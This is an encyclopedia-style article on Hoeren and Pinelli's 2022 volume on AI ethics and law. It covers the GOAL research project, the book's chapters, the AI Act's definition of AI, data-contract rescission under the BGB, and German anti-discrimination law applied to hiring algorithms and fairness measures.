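# Thomas Hoeren and Stefan Pinelli's "Künstliche Intelligenz – Ethik und Recht"

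## The book, its origins and its reception

*Künstliche Intelligenz – Ethik und Recht* (Artificial Intelligence: Ethics and Law) is a German collection of fourteen chapters on the ethics of artificial intelligence and the law that applies, or should apply, to it. Thomas Hoeren and Stefan Pinelli edited the volume, which the Munich publisher C.H.Beck published in 2022 at just under 400 pages (ISBN 978 3 406 77388 4). The contributors are lawyers, computer scientists, ethicists and technology assessors (researchers who study a technology's social consequences while it can still be changed). Much of the volume concerns automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make decisions about people or to prepare such decisions for a human to confirm. For example, an employer uses ADM if a program sorts its job applications, even if a personnel officer signs every rejection.

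Three laws form the background to the book. The Allgemeines Gleichbehandlungsgesetz (AGG), Germany's general equal treatment act of 2006, forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex or ethnic origin in employment and parts of everyday commerce. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU regulation of 2016, governs what companies and public bodies may do with personal data. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The book appeared between those dates, so its contributors could at most respond to a draft.

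Hoeren is a professor of information, media and business law at the University of Münster, where he has headed the Institute for Information, Telecommunications and Media Law (ITM) since 1997. Until the end of 2011 he also sat as a judge on the intellectual property senate of the Düsseldorf court of appeal. Pinelli is a practising lawyer in Wolfsburg. The two had already written *Agile Programmierung* (Hoeren and Pinelli, 2018), an article in the law journal *MultiMedia und Recht* (MMR) on the legal problems of developing software in short cycles. They later published a handbook of data law, *Datenrecht* (Hoeren and Pinelli, 2025). Their shared field is the law of software and data, and their opening chapter in the volume, which sets out three "myths" about AI, also covers data as the subject of contracts and the return and deletion of data.

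### The GOAL project

Many of the contributors had links to one research project, "Governance of and by Algorithms" (GOAL). The German Federal Ministry for Education and Research funded it, as Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*. Hoeren was GOAL's spokesperson. The project's name covers both the rules that society sets for algorithms and the use of algorithms to govern. The work in Münster emphasised the rules. According to ITM's *Presentation on AI and law at the Think Tank Digitales Münsterland*, the GOAL researchers Yannik Borutta, Matthias Haag and Johannes Kevekordes worked on how to regulate AI in fields including discrimination, patent and liability law.

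Other universities supplied the other disciplines. GOAL held an online summer school in June 2020, and its programme, ITM's *Summer School vom 23.-24. Juni 2020*, has separate blocks for the Algorithm Accountability Lab in Kaiserslautern, which the computer scientist Katharina Zweig heads, and for a Hamburg group on ethics in information technology. A third group, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, works on technology assessment and includes Orwat and most of his co-authors. About 50 people attended the summer school, according to ITM's *Report from the GOAL-Summer School, 23-24 June 2020*, and the lectures ranged from computer science and law to ethics and economics. The project also invited outside experts to internal talks, including Karen Yeung of Birmingham and Nadezhda Purtova of Tilburg. ITM reports that the Münster group advised a Dutch research consortium studying AI regulation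 for the government of the Netherlands. ITM's *Projects* page now lists GOAL as completed.

GOAL's international conference took place online on 8 and 9 April 2021, with about 80 participants. ITM's report lists eighteen speakers and moderators. Nine of them, including Hoeren, also wrote for the volume.

Four of the talks were on subjects close to those of later chapters. In "Is Fairness by Unawareness fair?", Zweig discussed whether a decision procedure should take account of protected attributes, such as sex or ethnic origin, which the law forbids as grounds for unequal treatment. Zweig also used practical cases to show how human discrimination gets into training data and from there into ADM systems. The eighth chapter, "Fairness by awareness?", which Zweig wrote with Hanna Hoffmann and two others, covers the same subject. Christian Djeffal of the Technical University of Munich talked about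 digital technologies and the gradual reconfiguration of democracy, and wrote the ninth chapter, *KI, Demokratie und das Recht* (2022), or "AI, democracy and the law". Carsten Orwat spoke on the difficulties of regulating the risks of AI and ADM, the subject of the tenth chapter. Christina Timko of Bochum presented research on software developers, whom the last chapter also discusses.

The remaining speakers' chapters match their conference contributions less closely. Hoffmann and Kevekordes argued at the conference that citizens must be able to understand and evaluate the decisions that algorithms make about them, and examined whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. Neither of their chapters is mainly about this subject. Catharina Rudschies of Hamburg and her co-speaker Mattis Jacobs described ADM systems as evolving ecosystems of people and technology, but Rudschies wrote in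 the volume about ethics guidelines. Nikolas Guggenberger, then at Yale Law School, moderated a panel on transparency in algorithmic decisions but gave no talk. Part of his chapter covers the problems of transparency and predictability.

The best-known guests do not appear among the authors. Sandra Wachter of Oxford opened the conference with a lecture on how the inequality of Western societies enters machine learning through its data, and held that AI should become fairer than human decision-makers. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin disputed that AI is necessarily opaque, since developers can design it to be far more transparent. Reuben Binns, Frank Pasquale and Linnet Taylor spoke too. None of the five has a chapter, so the volume is not a record of the conference. (A book with almost the same title is one: *Künstliche Intelligenz, Ethik und Recht*, which Matthias Knauff and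 others edited, prints the talks from a Taiwanese-German-Austrian online conference of 2022.)

It is therefore a fairly safe inference, from names and subjects, that the volume grew out of GOAL. If Haag and Borutta of the Münster group count alongside the nine from the conference, eleven of the fourteen chapters have at least one author who worked in the project or took part in its conference. A twelfth has a weaker tie. Orwat and colleagues thank ten people for comments on their paper, and five of them wrote for the volume: Rudschies, Timko, Ingrid Schneider, Marc Hauer and Armin Grunwald, the author of the third chapter. Only Dorn, on users, and Lin, on China, have no visible connection. Hoeren may simply have asked colleagues he already knew, without the project having planned a book.

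### Structure

The table lists each chapter's title in English and its approximate length, counted from its first page to the first page of the next chapter.

| Chapter | Authors | Subject | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hoeren, Pinelli | AI, ethics and law: challenges and perspective | 16 |
| 2 | Dorn | Easier living: AI from the user's point of view | 28 |
| 3 | Grunwald | Responsible design of AI systems | 22 |
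| 4 | Rudschies, Schneider, Simon | The heterogeneity of AI ethics guidelines (in English) | 26 |
| 5 | Guggenberger | Algorithmic decisions between process and fairness (in English) | 26 |
| 6 | Haag | Algorithmic discrimination under the AGG and the EU equal treatment directives | 22 |
| 7 | Kevekordes, Hauer, Amir Haeri | Legal assessment of possible fairness measures | 50 |
| 8 | Hoffmann, Vogt, Hauer, Zweig | Fairness by awareness? Protected attributes in algorithmic decisions | 30 |
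| 9 | Djeffal | AI, democracy and the law | 34 |
| 10 | Orwat, Bareis, Folberth, Jahnel, Wadephul | Risk regulation of AI and automated decisions | 34 |
| 11 | Haag, Risthaus | Regulating AI: the GDPR as a model? | 34 |
| 12 | Lin | AI and automatic enforcement in China (in English) | 20 |
| 13 | Borutta | Intellectual property protection of AI systems | 20 |
| 14 | Timko, Schmidt, Niederstadt, Roos | Software developers on software development | 26 |

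Discrimination (chapters 5 to 8) and regulation (chapters 9 to 12) each take up about a third of the book, at 128 and 122 pages. Ethics in the narrower sense gets much less space than the title suggests. Chapter 7, by far the longest, compares what German law requires of hiring decisions with six fairness measures, which are mathematical conditions that a decision system must meet to count as fair.

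The book has no chapter on civil liability, the question of who pays when an AI system causes damage. The gap is odd given the work of the Münster group. Haag lectured on this subject to a regional business network in September 2020, and ITM's account of the evening mentions liability both for faulty AI and for damage caused by AI that is not faulty. In the book, Haag writes about discrimination and the GDPR instead. The closest the book comes to discussing liability is in the sixth chapter, where a part on attribution considers whether the German labour courts' rules on responsibility for third parties also apply to AI systems.

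### Users, neural networks and developers

Three chapters fall outside the debates on guidelines, discrimination and regulation, and Dorn's is the least legal of them. It begins with the data that connected household and industrial devices produce, then moves on to interface design, for which Dorn sets out a cycle of analysing, designing, making a design tangible and testing it. The examples are telemedicine, predictive maintenance (servicing a machine when the data point to a coming fault), voice assistants and chatbots. A longer part covers the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel when a figure looks almost human. Dorn reviews explanations from neuropsychology, evolutionary biology, the psychology of expression and media psychology, then discusses ways of overcoming the effect and the idea of social robots as a species of their own. The chapter closes with the trade-off between convenience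 and security and the fear of outside control. It is useful to lawyers mainly as a reminder that people first meet AI as a product, and that its design affects how far they trust it.

Borutta examines what a company can own in a neural network. The network's topology is the arrangement of its layers and connections, which engineers choose. The trained network also contains weights, which are numbers that a training procedure has adjusted until the network performs its task. Borutta considers whether copyright law protects the topology and the trained network, and then turns to patents and trade secrets.

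Copyright is difficult to apply because of how such a system arises. German law protects a computer program and its preparatory design material if it is its author's own intellectual creation. A topology can plausibly meet that condition, though it is debatable whether an arrangement of layers is a program, design material for one, or some other kind of work. Borutta considers each possibility. The trained network is a harder case because nobody writes the weights one by one. Borutta considers protecting it as a program and also as a database. Database protection is clearly difficult to justify because the law defines a database as a collection of independent elements, and a single weight has almost no meaning without the others.

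Patent law excludes computer programs "as such", so an applicant has to show a technical contribution beyond the program itself. Trade secret law does not require creativity, but the owner must take appropriate steps to keep the information secret. Kevekordes gave examples of such steps at the business network's meeting in 2020. The protection lasts only as long as the information stays secret, which is less of a problem for a firm that runs its model on its own servers than for one that hands the model to customers.

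Borutta spoke at the same meeting on the related question of whether anyone can patent an invention generated by an AI system. According to ITM, Borutta concluded that current law hardly allows this and that a reform would first have to settle who should own the right. This conclusion does not transfer to the chapter, which concerns the AI system itself rather than what it produces.

Timko, Schmidt, Niederstadt and Roos contribute an empirical study of software developers, which uses a questionnaire and ends with recommendations. Timko's conference talk described what is probably the same research, in which the team interviewed developers to find out how far the values of people who make apps match clients' expectations and the market's business models. The interviews also covered developers' views on the need for governance and consumer protection, and the risks of software that steers its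 users' behaviour, including the risk of discrimination. ITM reports that the researchers then presented possible protective measures and alternative incentives and business models. The approach is clearly useful because a duty of fair or transparent design falls in practice on developers, and appealing to their conscience will achieve little if their clients pay for the opposite. However, interviews and questionnaires record what developers think of their work, which can differ from what they build.

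### Reception

A general web search turns up no review of the volume, but one may exist, since German law journals such as MMR and *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift* limit most back issues to subscribers. The German National Library lists the volume, but it catalogues practically every book from a German publisher.

The traces that do exist are mostly of parallel papers in English. ITM announced a paper on the legal assessment of possible fairness measures by Kevekordes, Hauer and Maryam Amir Haeri, who also wrote the seventh chapter, on the same subject. An English version, "Legal perspective on possible fairness measures", uses hiring as its example, as the chapter does. *Fairness in AI* (2024), written by researchers outside Germany for an EU-funded project on the gap between algorithms and law, cites the English version. The citation does not show whether they had read the German book.

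The tenth chapter also has a companion paper by the same five authors, Orwat and colleagues. It was released as a preprint in November 2022 and uses the Commission's proposal for an AI Act as its main example. Language and access probably explain much of this pattern. Computer scientists who work on fairness read and cite in English, and they prefer texts they can download. A printed German collection from a law publisher is likely to be read mainly by German lawyers, who would cite it in commentaries and journals that a web search covers poorly.

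## The editors' opening chapter and the limits of AI ethics

Hoeren and Pinelli begin the volume by naming three "myths": that AI has a clear definition, that AI ethics exists, and that the law sets clear requirements for AI. Each myth gets two or three pages, and most of the rest of the chapter is about data contracts. The headings show which beliefs the editors reject, but not why. They cover the same subjects at more length in an article on data contracts, *Daten im Rechtsverkehr* (Hoeren and Pinelli, 2020), and in their handbook *Datenrecht*, whose main text dates from November 2024 and which they updated in August 2026. Their arguments in the chapter may differ from those in either work.

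### A clear definition of AI

When the volume appeared, the closest Europe had to a legal definition of AI was in the Commission's draft AI Act. The draft treated software as AI if its developers had used a technique from an attached list and if it produced outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals that people had set. The long list included machine learning and systems of logical rules, but also statistical methods, search and optimisation. Orwat and colleagues, writing in late 2022, still found no commonly accepted definition, so they considered only ADM systems.

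The final Act dropped the list. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that can operate with varying degrees of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It infers from its inputs, for explicit or implicit goals, how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Hoeren and Pinelli note that some of these elements exclude almost nothing, since nearly every computer program runs on a machine and influences its surroundings. They see the degree of autonomy as the decisive criterion. However, the Act's recitals describe autonomy as the ability to work to some extent without human intervention. A thermostat can do this, and the editors concede that fairly ordinary household devices can.

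They answer this objection by saying that the elements work together, so a system must also be adaptable and must infer how to produce its outputs. But adaptability is not required, because the text they quote says only that a system "may" adapt. A program that never changes after its sale can still be AI. That leaves inference to separate AI from other software.

The Commission's guidelines on the definition, published in February 2025, likewise treat adaptiveness as optional and inference as indispensable. They exclude basic data processing, classical chess programs and forecasts that only project an average. They also place some uses of linear and logistic regression outside the definition. Banks have long used logistic regression to score loan applicants. The 2021 draft clearly covered this method, but it is now uncertain whether the law does. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission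 considers an exhaustive list impossible.

Hoeren and Pinelli expected in 2024 that the definition of AI would cause less uncertainty in practice than many lawyers had feared. They still advise firms to treat doubtful systems as AI as a precaution, in effect admitting that the definition does not settle the hard cases. It works well enough for chatbots and face recognition systems but is harder to apply to older statistical software, which can affect a loan applicant just as much.

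### Whether AI ethics exists

The editors call "KI-Ethik gibt es" ("AI ethics exists") a myth. They may mean that nobody has agreed on a body of AI ethics, or that ethics achieves nothing without law. The fourth chapter, by Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, is mainly relevant to the first reading. It compares ethics guidelines by type of issuing organisation, type of document, length, depth, drafting method, and how they describe ethics and its role in governance.

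*Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* (Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, 2021), a related paper by the same three researchers, cites a then-forthcoming analysis that is probably this one. It reports the analysis's main result, that the organisations behind the guidelines have different ideas of what ethics is and therefore produce documents that differ in form. The 2021 paper itself examines content. It covers 40 English-language documents from 2016 to 2019, 14 from public bodies, 14 from experts and 12 from companies and other private actors. The researchers read every document twice and recorded each principle it mentioned, 49 in all.

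The documents largely agree on some principles, but the groups differ sharply on others. Transparency appears in 97.5% of the documents, privacy in 87.5%, and non-discrimination or fairness in 82.5%. Responsibility, explainability, safety and accountability each appear in at least 75%. Freedom appears in ten of the 14 public documents and nine of the 14 expert ones, but in none of the private ones, which also omit dignity and autonomy. Democracy and the rule of law appear in ten public documents but only one private one. In it, the software company Unity Technologies promises not to "knowingly" develop tools that interfere with democratic government. Sustainability is almost as rare in the private documents.

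Several earlier reviews tried to identify the core of AI ethics by counting how many guidelines included each principle. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff 2020) compared 22 guidelines and identified privacy, fairness and accountability as minimum requirements. Rudschies and colleagues compared four such reviews and found that only justice and fairness appeared in all of them. In their own sample, private actors wrote 12 of the 40 documents, so a principle that all 12 omit can appear in at most 70% of the sample. With a 75% cut-off, private actors could therefore exclude a principle from the core even if every other document included it.

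The figures are limited by the sample, which leaves out guidelines in other languages and contains very few from the Global South. The method also counts a passing mention as much as a headline, so it is better at showing what a group ignores than what it values most. Five of the private documents endorse human rights in general, which include freedom and dignity, but the researchers point out that the same companies mention privacy, another human right, separately.

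Critics call it "ethics washing" when an organisation uses ethical commitments to look responsible while avoiding stricter duties. Orwat and colleagues ask whether some guidelines demand less than existing law, which would make them ethics washing. The findings on companies give this suspicion some support. Private actors prefer principles for which technical fixes exist, as Hagendorff had suggested, and Rudschies and colleagues add that they also prefer principles that legislation already covers, such as privacy, non-discrimination and safety. A company's promise to respect privacy adds little if the GDPR already requires it. Still, restating the law in plain words can help engineers who don't read regulations, and comparing documents cannot show companies' motives or conduct. Their omission of freedom, democracy and sustainability is more revealing than their repetition of the law, because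 a voluntary commitment would add most to the law in those areas.

The disagreement therefore counts against a single, settled AI ethics, but not against ethical argument about AI. Rudschies and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion to the editors' heading, arguing that the debate should acknowledge and use the plurality of values. They also suggest making the debate less confused by separating values such as equality, principles such as responsibility, and requirements that a system can meet, such as auditability. Guidelines list all three as if they were the same kind of thing. Separating them may show that two organisations share a value and differ only on the means.

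### Ethics as a way of shaping technology

The third chapter, by Armin Grunwald of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, treats technology assessment, law and ethics together as ways of shaping AI systems. It discusses digital technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and that society can only adapt. If that belief were true, ethics could do little to influence technology. The chapter ends by discussing how ethical and legal responsibility is distributed.

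Grunwald's example is the self-driving car. The chapter discusses the well-known dilemma in which a car cannot avoid hitting somebody and its software determines whom, as well as emergencies, the adaptation that the cars require, privacy and surveillance, who has final control, and the balance between freedom and safety. Engineers and legislators face most of these questions long before any accident. For example, a car that records its surroundings to drive safely also records everyone who walks past, and somebody has to decide how long to keep the pictures.

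German law on these cars is good evidence against the claim that AI ethics is a myth. In 2017 a government-appointed ethics commission, of which Grunwald was a member, held that software must not choose between potential victims by personal features such as age or sex. In 2021 the German parliament made this principle binding by adding a rule to this effect to the Road Traffic Act. But the commission had a narrow question, an official mandate and a legislature waiting for its answer, and few of the 40 guidelines had any of these advantages.

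Grunwald has since worked on broader questions, as part of the working group that prepared the German Ethics Council's 287-page opinion on humans and machines. In *Statement* (Landgraf 2023), a press release from the Karlsruhe institute, he says the council insists that humans are consciously acting beings with intentions and freedom, and derives rules for dealing with AI from this. An ethics of AI that leaves out freedom would lose the basis for these rules.

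### Clear legal requirements

The remaining myth is that the law already makes developers' obligations clear. According to Orwat and colleagues, legal certainty would require criteria for relevant risks that are concrete enough to rule out arbitrary assessments. Developers must be able to design and invest by these criteria, and authorities must be able to use them to defend their decisions against legal challenges. The GDPR and the AGG meet these requirements poorly. Both are compromises between competing interests, and they often leave room for a judge to weigh the circumstances of a case after the event. Such rules are difficult to turn into general standards for systems that do not exist yet.

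The draft AI Act, for example, required high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A developer of software for sorting job applications cannot tell from that word whether one wrong rejection in twenty is too many. Open terms can work once courts have clarified them. The German Civil Code (BGB) has required "good faith" since 1900, and thousands of cases have given the term a fairly precise meaning. But this takes decades, and a developer has to choose a design now. In the handbook, Hoeren and Pinelli report a similar criticism of the final Act, that firms have to fulfil duties before the Commission has issued the guidelines meant to explain them.

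The editors are more confident in existing contract law. In their 2020 article, Hoeren and Pinelli conclude that the "good old" BGB can cope with data contracts and warn against turning too quickly to copyright, consumer or data protection law. The article covers raw data not linked to persons, such as machine readings. It does not discuss AI training, but its reasoning applies quite directly to that as well.

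### Training data and a rescinded contract

Suppose a manufacturer sells a software firm two million vibration readings from its factory presses for €200,000. The firm uses them to train a model that predicts when a bearing will fail, but pays only half the price. The manufacturer sets a deadline for the rest, the firm misses it, and the manufacturer rescinds the contract.

Hoeren and Pinelli classify such a deal as a sale. Section 453 BGB extends sales law to "other objects", and the legislator's examples include electricity, know-how and software. They reject classifying the deal as a copyright licence because the special right in databases protects the effort of arranging data, not the effort of producing them. Rosenkranz and Scheufen, in *Die Lizenzierung von nicht-personenbezogenen Daten*, find several types of contract suitable for licensing non-personal data and recommend know-how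 agreements as a model. The classification matters because, if the firm had only rented access for a period, the manufacturer would normally terminate the contract for the future instead of unwinding it.

After rescission of a sale, section 346 BGB obliges each side to return what it has received. This is awkward for data, since the manufacturer still has the original and the firm may have any number of copies. In practice, the firm deletes its copies instead of returning them. If the manufacturer does want the file back, Hoeren and Pinelli suggest checking it with a cryptographic checksum, a short value calculated from the whole file. If the value is different when the file comes back, the file has very probably changed.

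Proving deletion is harder. Parties sometimes use a notarised declaration, but courts increasingly doubt that this is effective. According to the article, only shredding or demagnetising the storage medium removes data completely. The authors therefore favour a duty to make data unusable, which encryption could also satisfy.

Even perfect deletion would leave the model as it was. Training changes the model's weights slightly each time a prediction misses the recorded readings, so the finished weights reflect all the readings together, and normally nobody can point to the part that came from a particular one. The model does not consult the file when it makes a prediction, so it works equally well after the file has gone. To remove the influence of the data reliably, the firm would have to train a new model without them. (Some models do memorise individual records, and the manufacturer could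 then argue that the model itself contains a copy.)

If Hoeren and Pinelli are right, the law does not require retraining. They argue that a buyer need not hand over the knowledge and products it has developed from the data. Section 346 covers benefits that a party has drawn from the object, but read literally, it would require the buyer to surrender every product and service based on what it had learned, which cannot be the purpose of the rule.

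A party must pay compensation if the nature of what it received rules out return, and the agreed price determines the amount. The law makes an exception for deterioration through normal use, but the authors consider it inapplicable here. In the example, the manufacturer refunds the €100,000 it has received and the firm owes €200,000 in compensation. On balance, the firm pays the missing €100,000 and keeps its model, as if it had performed the contract. The authors think this makes economic sense, because the price should already reflect the uses a buyer can make of the data, and anything beyond it would be very hard to calculate. But they conclude that the rules are a poor match for the data market. The assumption about the price is weak for AI, because a seller of vibration readings may have no idea what a model trained on them will earn.

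If the firm had instead paid in full and then rescinded because half the timestamps were wrong, it would first have to show a defect, and German law has few rules on the quality of information. The traditional view is that the buyer of a book has no protected expectation that its contents are correct. In 2020, Hoeren and Pinelli called for data quality standards but also concluded that sellers could shift most of the risk of defects to the buyer in their standard terms. The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, has narrowed this freedom. Under its Article 13, a term that one business imposes on another is not binding if, for example, it excludes all remedies for non-performance.

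In other respects the Data Act helps little with unwinding a sale. It mainly governs access to the data that connected products generate, as Paal notes in a presentation on EU data law, and the AI Act has hardly any rules on the data that go into a system. However, if a recipient obtains data under the Data Act's access rules by deception or uses them for an unauthorised purpose, Article 11 allows the data holder to demand not only deletion but also, under certain conditions, an end to the use of goods and services based on knowledge from the data. These could include a model. The remedy is not available against the software firm in the example, because the firm has merely failed to pay for data it bought.

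The manufacturer should have covered the model in the contract. It could have started from the Commission's non-binding model terms for data contracts, which Hoeren and Pinelli recommend for matters such as payment and trade secrets. A clause could require the firm to stop using the model after rescission, to retrain it, or to pay a share of its earnings. In *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) propose a similar approach for public regulation. They argue that the law should bind a trained model to a purpose because a company's power comes from the model rather than the training data. A contract can impose such limits only on its parties. Hoeren and Pinelli hold that restrictions on data cannot take effect against everyone, and the same is presumably true of restrictions on a model. If the software firm has already sold the model to a third company,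 the manufacturer can claim damages from the firm but will probably have no contractual claim against the buyer.

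## Discrimination by algorithms and German equality law

Chapters 5 to 8 of the volume discuss how well German equality law, which was developed to deal with people who reject others for bad reasons, works when a program rejects them. The AGG protects six characteristics: ethnic origin (the Act also still uses the word "race"), sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual identity. It counts job applicants as employees, so an employer may not disadvantage them on any of these grounds.

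Section 3 of the Act distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone else in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute, such as rejecting a job applicant because she is a woman. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral provision, criterion or procedure puts one group at a particular disadvantage. For example, a rule against gaps in a CV mostly harms people who have cared for children. An employer can defend a neutral criterion by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. The exceptions for direct discrimination are much narrower.

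### Whether a program can "treat" an applicant

In the sixth chapter, Haag considers whether "treatment" under the AGG and the four EU directives behind it requires a human act, as the German word *Behandlung* ordinarily implies. If it did, an applicant whom a program rejected before anyone read the file might have no claim for direct discrimination. Haag also discusses whether an algorithm can supply the "provision, criterion or practice" that indirect discrimination requires.

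There are good reasons not to read the word so narrowly. Someone at the company chose the program and decided to act on its results, and both are human acts. The GDPR also generally forbids employers to leave such decisions entirely to software, so a person should be involved in most rejections. In *Legal perspective on possible fairness measures* (2021), the English paper behind the seventh chapter, Kevekordes, Hauer and Amir Haeri find that only the AGG's rules on harassment require human conduct.

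It is harder to say who is responsible for the output. Haag discusses whether a new rule on attribution is needed or whether the courts could instead extend their case law on third parties. In 2004 the Federal Labour Court held that an employer is generally responsible for a job advertisement that is not gender-neutral, even if the public employment agency placed it. An employer who leaves the sorting to purchased software is in a similar position, but may be unable to see a fault in the program, whereas anyone can read an advertisement.

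The AGG also requires that the disadvantage occur because of the protected attribute. For German courts, it is enough if the attribute was one of several motives. A program has no motives and relies on patterns from past data, so Haag distinguishes causation from correlation and considers what the employer must have known. The *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes (AGG)* (2026), the civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's comment on the reform of the Act, gives the example of a system that uses applicants' school-leaving date in place of their age, and an employer who never examines the model will not notice this.

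Fault, which Haag also examines, is less of an obstacle. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer's liability for sex discrimination cannot depend on fault, and the AGG does not require it for non-material compensation, which rejected applicants typically claim.

Haag ends with a proposal for reform. One simple solution, which may or may not be Haag's, would be a provision treating a program's output as the act of the employer who uses it. This would settle both the question of treatment and that of attribution, but an applicant would still have to link the rejection to a protected attribute.

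### American and European approaches

Chapter 5, by Guggenberger, compares the US and EU debates and moves from discrimination law to the broader idea of fairness. The US Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) that a neutral hiring test can be unlawful because of its effects, a doctrine known as "disparate impact". Kevekordes and colleagues trace the European concept of indirect discrimination back to it.

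American practice relies more on numbers. Under the "80% rule", a rule of thumb for employee selection, a procedure looks suspicious if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of another's. An employer can justify the difference, but Höltgen and Oliver (2025) explain in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* that the justification fails if another procedure would serve the same purpose with a less discriminatory result. The Court of Justice, by contrast, asks whether a rule disadvantages "considerably more" workers of one sex and has set no general threshold. According to Kevekordes and colleagues, judges in Europe have mostly preferred common sense to statistics, and national courts have used different tests.

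A developer can therefore aim for a numerical threshold in the United States but not in Europe, though this is not purely an advantage. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of research from several disciplines, finds that the 80% rule has strongly influenced the field despite frequent criticism, and that most measures treat hiring as a single decision without its context. The American position has also become less stable since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority.

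### Six measures of fairness

The seventh chapter has nearly the same structure as the 2021 paper. The following account of the six measures relies on that paper. Let D be the tool's decision (1 if it selects the applicant), Y the applicant's true qualification (1 if qualified) and A the applicant's group.

Independence requires men and women to be selected at the same rate, so P(D=1|A) must not depend on A. Separation requires qualified men and qualified women to have the same chance of selection, and likewise for unqualified men and women, so P(D=1|Y,A) must not depend on A. Sufficiency requires selected men and selected women to be equally likely to be qualified, and likewise for the men and women the tool rejects, so P(Y=1|D,A) must not depend on A.

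Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs. Fifty of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified applicants in each group.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 30 |
| Selected | 50 | 38 |
| Qualified among the selected | 40 (80%) | 24 (about 63%) |
| Qualified among the rejected | 10 of 50 (20%) | 6 of 62 (about 10%) |

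The tool satisfies separation by construction. It fails independence because it selects 50% of the men and 38% of the women, and it would also fail the 80% rule, since 38 is only 76% of 50. It fails sufficiency because a positive result is more likely to be correct for a man than for a woman. This happens without any programming error, because the tool has the same error rates in both groups but more of the women are unqualified, so more of its positive results for women are mistakes. Except in special cases, such as groups with equal shares of qualified people or a tool that never errs, no system can satisfy any two of these three conditions at once.

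Conditional independence requires equal selection rates only among people who share a chosen characteristic. In the paper's example, 600 men and 400 women apply, and 360 men and 160 women have grades above a threshold. The tool selects 72 of these men and 32 of these women, or 20% of each group. Overall, it selects 12% of the men and 8% of the women, so it satisfies conditional independence but not unconditional independence.

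Individual fairness requires similar results for similar people, regardless of the groups they belong to. Someone must first decide how to measure similarity between applicants, for instance how many years of experience make up for a worse degree.

Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant would have received the same result if they had belonged to another group. Sex may have influenced other entries in the applicant's file, so changing "male" to "female" is not enough to test this. The developer therefore draws a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes influence which. In the paper's example, sex and knowledge both influence an applicant's grades. To test the system on Bob, the developer estimates Bob's knowledge from his grades, changes his sex, recalculates what grades a woman with the same knowledge would have had, and runs the model again. The test's reliability depends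 on the graph's accuracy, and many different graphs can fit the same data.

### What counts as qualified

Separation and sufficiency depend on a record of who is qualified, which researchers call the ground truth. In hiring, this record usually consists of earlier decisions or performance reviews. If managers underrated women in the past, the record contains their error.

In the example, suppose that 20 of the 70 women whom the record lists as unqualified were in fact qualified. Then half of the women are qualified, as are half of the men. If the tool selects these 20 at the same rate as the others on the list, it picks four of them. It therefore selects 28 of the 50 qualified women, or 56%, compared with 80% of the qualified men. An auditor who used the firm's record would still find separation satisfied. The auditor could check independence without that record, and the gap between the selection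 rates of 50% for men and 38% for women would at least have given a reason to look more closely.

Kevekordes and colleagues see no easy solution. Technical methods can reduce bias in data but cannot yet eliminate it. A public reference data set would have to record the "true" outcome for every person in it, and they believe a liberal society ends when the state prescribes who ought to get a job. That is a strong conclusion to draw about a testing tool, but the practical objection is sound, because the officials compiling the data would face the same uncertainty about who is qualified.

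### The legal verdicts

EU and German law normally examine how a decision came about. Kevekordes and colleagues argue that this approach fails for opaque systems such as neural networks, because a judge cannot tell whether a result came from open unequal treatment or from a neutral criterion. They think the EU directives will need a new concept of discrimination covering both forms. Until then, fairness measures could help define "less favourable treatment", provided they comply with higher-ranking law.

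They reject independence for this purpose, partly because a firm could satisfy it by choosing the best men and random women. Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU and section 5 of the AGG do permit advantages for disadvantaged groups, but only as exceptions, and including a quota in the definition of discrimination would make the exception the rule. They also argue, drawing on Kant and the German and French constitutional traditions, that quotas violate a person's freedom to develop individually. The argument about exceptions is more convincing because it follows from the structure of the treaty, whereas the EU Charter does not expressly mention the general freedom on which the second argument relies.

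Conditional independence is better because the conditions can be things that applicants can influence. But somebody has to choose them, and parliament cannot do so for every kind of job, which gives lobbyists a chance to shape the choice. Grades also depend partly on household income, so a rule that guarantees equal chances above a certain grade does not help people whom poverty kept below it.

The authors consider separation compatible with EU law if legislators also regulate data quality and leave room for separate measures to support disadvantaged groups. They accept sufficiency only where unequal rates of false positives do not infringe anyone's rights. They warn of cases like COMPAS, an American program that predicted reoffending and wrongly classed black defendants as dangerous more often than others. They argue that promoting an unqualified employee harms nobody's rights in this way.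 This overlooks false negatives. Sufficiency can also allow a tool to reject qualified people more often in one group than in another, which is the error that matters to a job applicant.

Their rejection of individual fairness is their least persuasive conclusion. They argue that a distance measure is modelled on the majority and penalises people with unusual combinations of skills, and so pushes minorities to conform. A crude measure would do this, but courts must also judge similarity under the AGG, which relies on comparing people in a "comparable situation".

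They find counterfactual fairness the most promising and the most troubling. It serves the aim of equality law, which is that sex should not influence a decision. But to achieve this, a system may have to value the same grade differently for men and women, which is open unequal treatment and therefore direct discrimination. They suggest that domain experts, such as a personnel manager, an equal opportunities officer and the model's developer, draw the causal graph, and that courts check it only for glaring errors. They want legislators to explore the idea further. In the meantime, they would use fairness measures as a warning signal for authorities and judges instead of building them into models.

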